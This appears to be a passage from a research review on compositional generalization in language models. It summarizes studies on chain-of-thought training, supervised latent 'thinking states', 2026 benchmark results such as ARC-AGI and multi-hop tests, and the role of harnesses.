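### Training on written steps

Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, studied the effect of including the written step in the training data. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts about 2,000 entities, with 200 relations. The model trained on every fact individually and on combinations of 95% of the facts, leaving the other 5% isolated. The training data had 7.2 combinations for each combined fact.

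When Yao and colleagues trained the model to give only the final answer, it learned to answer new questions about combined facts after very long training, but it never learned to answer questions about two isolated facts, even after millions of steps. When they trained it to write the bridge entity first, it became nearly perfect on new questions about combined facts within about 4,000 steps, and it also learned to chain isolated facts.

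Yao and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the probability of an answer into two factors:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, bridge) × P(bridge | question),

where the sum runs over possible bridge entities. Training on written steps teaches each factor separately, while training on direct answers teaches only the total. They prove a bound on the error for new combinations that has one term for each factor. The bound is therefore small when both steps resemble training, even if the pair is new.

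The second step differs slightly from recalling a single fact because the relation now comes before the person's name. The model still has to learn from the combined facts that it can do the lookup in this order, which may be why learning suffered when there were very few combinations. Above that minimum, though, a smaller ratio of combinations to single facts made the model learn to chain isolated facts faster.

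Separating the facts doesn't guarantee that the isolated questions combine relations in new ways, although Yao and colleagues describe them that way. Different facts can share a relation, as "Imagine, performer" and "Jealous Guy, performer" do. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can chain facts it has never seen in a combination than that it can join relations it has never seen together.

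They then used the logit lens and activation patching to locate the steps. In the model that wrote out the bridge entity, the bridge became readable at layer 3 for combined facts and layer 5 for isolated ones. The remaining layers passed it to the output. On the next pass, the model looked up the answer using the written bridge and the second relation, and made little use of the start of the question. In the model that answered directly, the bridge became readable at layer 5, which left only the upper layers for the second lookup.

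Yao and colleagues suggest that finding the bridge earlier helps because it leaves more layers for the second step. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, since the second written step starts again at the first layer. Isolated facts also worked when the bridge appeared at layer 5, and a transformer with only two layers learned the task with written steps.

Another of their tests suggests that reusing the layers matters more than writing a word. They took a model trained on written steps, put a blank where the bridge entity would normally go, and ran the layers twice, in effect turning the model into a looped transformer. The final answer was still readable at the blank position.

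The training steps don't all have to be correct. In a two-layer model, wrong final answers in fewer than 20% of the training chains did little damage. Chains in which both the bridge and the answer were wrong did much more harm, even when they made up 5% or 10% of the total.

### Supervising intermediate states

A model can also get feedback from its upper layers to its lower ones without writing a chain of thought before the answer. Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, published such a method in February 2026. The model reads its input in short chunks. After each chunk:

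1. A small added network takes vectors from near the top of the model and generates a short thought in words, or nothing if no step is needed.
2. A second added network compresses the thought into a fixed number of vectors.
3. The model adds these vectors to the next chunk near the bottom of the network.

Suppose the input says that a coin shows heads, then Alice flips it, then Bob flips it. The thoughts would be "heads", "tails" and "heads", each generated as soon as the text provides enough information. The thoughts don't lengthen the main model's context.

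Amos and colleagues give the model the correct thought for each chunk during training, so it doesn't have to find useful intermediate states itself. They get these thoughts by using rules or a stronger language model to match the steps of existing chains of thought to places in the input.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters on the coin and variable tasks below, and models with 1.5 billion on the other tasks. The coin and variable tests included sequences of up to 100 operations.

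| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Thinking States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions, facts in the fine-tuning data | 33.5% | 54.8% | 54.9% |
| Two-hop questions, facts from pretraining | 31.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% |
| Math word problems | 34.1% | 60.5% | 42.2% |
| Coin flips, trained on up to 10 | 54.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% |
| Changing variables, trained on up to 10 | 2.2% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
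| Changing variables, trained on up to 40 | 2.2% | 87.8% | 97.7% |

On two-hop questions, the method matched chain of thought and was about 20% faster. It also beat Coconut and iCoT, two methods that replace written steps with unlabeled internal ones, which scored between 29% and 36% on these questions. In a separate test on the math problems, accuracy was nearly 20 points higher when Amos and colleagues took the vectors from the deepest layers instead of the shallowest, as we would expect if the benefit comes from feeding the results of upper layers back to lower ones.

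The coin-flip results show that written steps don't guarantee productivity. All of the models reached 100% on sequences of the trained lengths, but the chain-of-thought model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on longer ones, so its chains had probably broken down.

Thinking States did much worse than chain of thought on math problems, partly because the question usually comes last and the model starts calculating before reaching it. Moving the question to the start of the problems the model got wrong raised overall accuracy from 42.2% to 48.7%.

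### Tests of models from 2026

Most of the failures in this research come from small networks, open-weight models or commercial models that have since been replaced, and many occurred when models answered without writing out reasoning steps. Reasoning models such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 had smaller compositionality gaps than models that answered directly.

Models have also become better at answering directly, but their accuracy still falls as chains grow. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% on two-hop questions to 34% on three-hop ones, and every model tested was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The newer GPT-6 Astra reliably answered a longer chain, but that result comes from a single question.

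The best models now do extremely well on the ARC-AGI tests, in which they have to work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-2 uses puzzles with colored grids, and ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments in which the model also has to discover the goal. ARC Prize, the organization behind the tests, lists these scores for November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |
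| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very quickly, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 by July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). For comparison, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without training solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. These scores are strong evidence that the best models can combine ideas in unfamiliar problems, but the tests aren't compositional splits, because nobody controls which combinations the models have seen.

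Other tests from 2026 found large weaknesses in slightly older models. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, took multiple-choice logic questions with one right answer, turned the four options into statements, and asked which combinations of them hold. The model has to select every correct combination on the list. For instance, if only statement I is true, "I or III" and "not II" are both correct. Models could use up to 65,536 tokens, including their reasoning.

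| Model or group | Original hard questions | Combined questions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 69.7% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.5% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.8% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.8% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| 30 graduate-level volunteers | 84.0% | 79.5% |

The models usually understood the individual statements. The researchers examined 408 failures and found errors in combining the statements in 90% of them and errors in judging the statements themselves in 21%. In 58% of all responses to combined questions, the model stopped after finding one or two correct combinations, even though it had identified others in its reasoning. The models may therefore struggle more with checking that an answer is complete than with understanding "or" and "not".

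The comparison with people is less reliable. The volunteers all answered the same 30 questions, while an adaptive procedure chose up to 60 questions of each kind to suit each model's estimated ability. Such a procedure tends to give stronger models harder questions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

Familiar wording can also mislead recent models. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the departure day to Monday, which removes the trick. Across 30 such pairs, nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A group of 100 people averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones.

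The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to get the altered version wrong. This fits the view that models reproduce frequent outputs, but it isn't a direct test of composition. The models also ran without extended reasoning, which might have helped them notice the change.

Long chains of reasoning were difficult even for models that reasoned at length. The *LongCoT* benchmark has 2,500 problems in chemistry, mathematics, computer science, chess and logic. Leading models could handle the individual steps, but solving a whole problem takes tens to hundreds of thousands of reasoning tokens. GPT-5.2 scored 9.8% and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1% when the test came out. Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim, in *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, similarly found that the accuracy of eight reasoning models fell to chance as logical deductions grew toward 22 steps. Newer models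 may do much better, as they did on ARC-AGI-3.

### Why success and failure can coexist

Leading systems now prove conjectures that had been open for decades and complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This seems to require combining known ideas in new ways. But Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, point out that language models can solve superhuman tasks and still be unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

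A system could prove a famous theorem and still fail on an arbitrary combination of invented operations, especially if it had to answer without writing out its reasoning. One reason is that a theorem needs only one correct proof, and the system can make many attempts to find it. To be systematic, a model has to handle every combination of the parts it knows, including ones that nobody would normally ask about.

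Models also do much better when their work can be checked. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will complete the whole task without an error only 37% of the time. If a proof checker or software test catches nine out of ten mistakes, and the model then corrects them, the figure rises to 90%. A model scored by exact match on a compositional split has no such chance to correct its mistakes.

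Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation. They argue that a good harness, the software that runs a model's tools and controls what it sees in each call, can divide an unfamiliar task into calls that are each familiar to the model.

Researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on short versions of six tasks that involve long texts, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. In the most successful harness, the model wrote a program that cut the text into pieces and passed them to new calls of the same model. To label items in a text eight times longer, the program only had to make more calls. Scores on long texts closely followed scores in training. Without a harness, the model often did better in training but struggled with longer texts.

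The program does much of the composing here, so the whole system can generalize in ways that the network alone does not. Some of the long texts also exceeded the network's normal context window, so the comparison partly measures how well it reads long inputs. A harness can matter for leading models too. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the harness preserved its reasoning between requests. (The second run used a lower reasoning setting, so extra reasoning effort doesn't explain the gain.)

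### What existing tests show about the gap with people

In August 2025, Griffiths, Brenden Lake (who helped create SCAN) and colleagues argued in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that neural networks were still less compositional than people but that the gap was smaller than ever. They pointed out that language models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to appear in training data. Even for the much older GPT-2, about 67% of generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence shared.

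These examples show that models can produce new combinations, but not that they reliably handle all related combinations. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in wording can change a model's behavior unexpectedly. They also argue that perfect rule-following is the wrong standard, since people make mistakes too. For example, knowledge of the world interferes with how both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. Griffiths and colleagues call for tests that differ more from the training data and treat people and machines fairly.

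Qi and colleagues argued in September 2026 that existing tests also leave out important kinds of reasoning. For example, a model that does well on SCAN may be unable to work out how actions interact, or which actions would produce a desired result. Their grid task requires both, and it accepts any sequence of actions that reaches the target. Their largest network solved only 15.8% of the hardest grid problems.

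Those problems were also longer than most of the training examples, but length doesn't fully explain why they were difficult. Every network solved fewer than 40% of the problems whose solutions contained two of the interactions that Qi and colleagues had built into the task, even though only 10.8% of those problems were longer than any training example.

When they supplied every action except the last, the largest network's first answer was right 65.3% of the time, compared with 79.6% on the ordinary test. It reached its ordinary test level only when they counted the best of eight answers. The network therefore seems to have had trouble following the effects of actions it was given, as well as choosing actions itself.

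Qi and colleagues' criticism of the tests is compatible with the claim that the gap with people has narrowed, because they trained only small networks (1 to 88 million parameters) and didn't test people. Leading models might do well on their task, since ARC puzzles also require inferring rules from examples of their effects.
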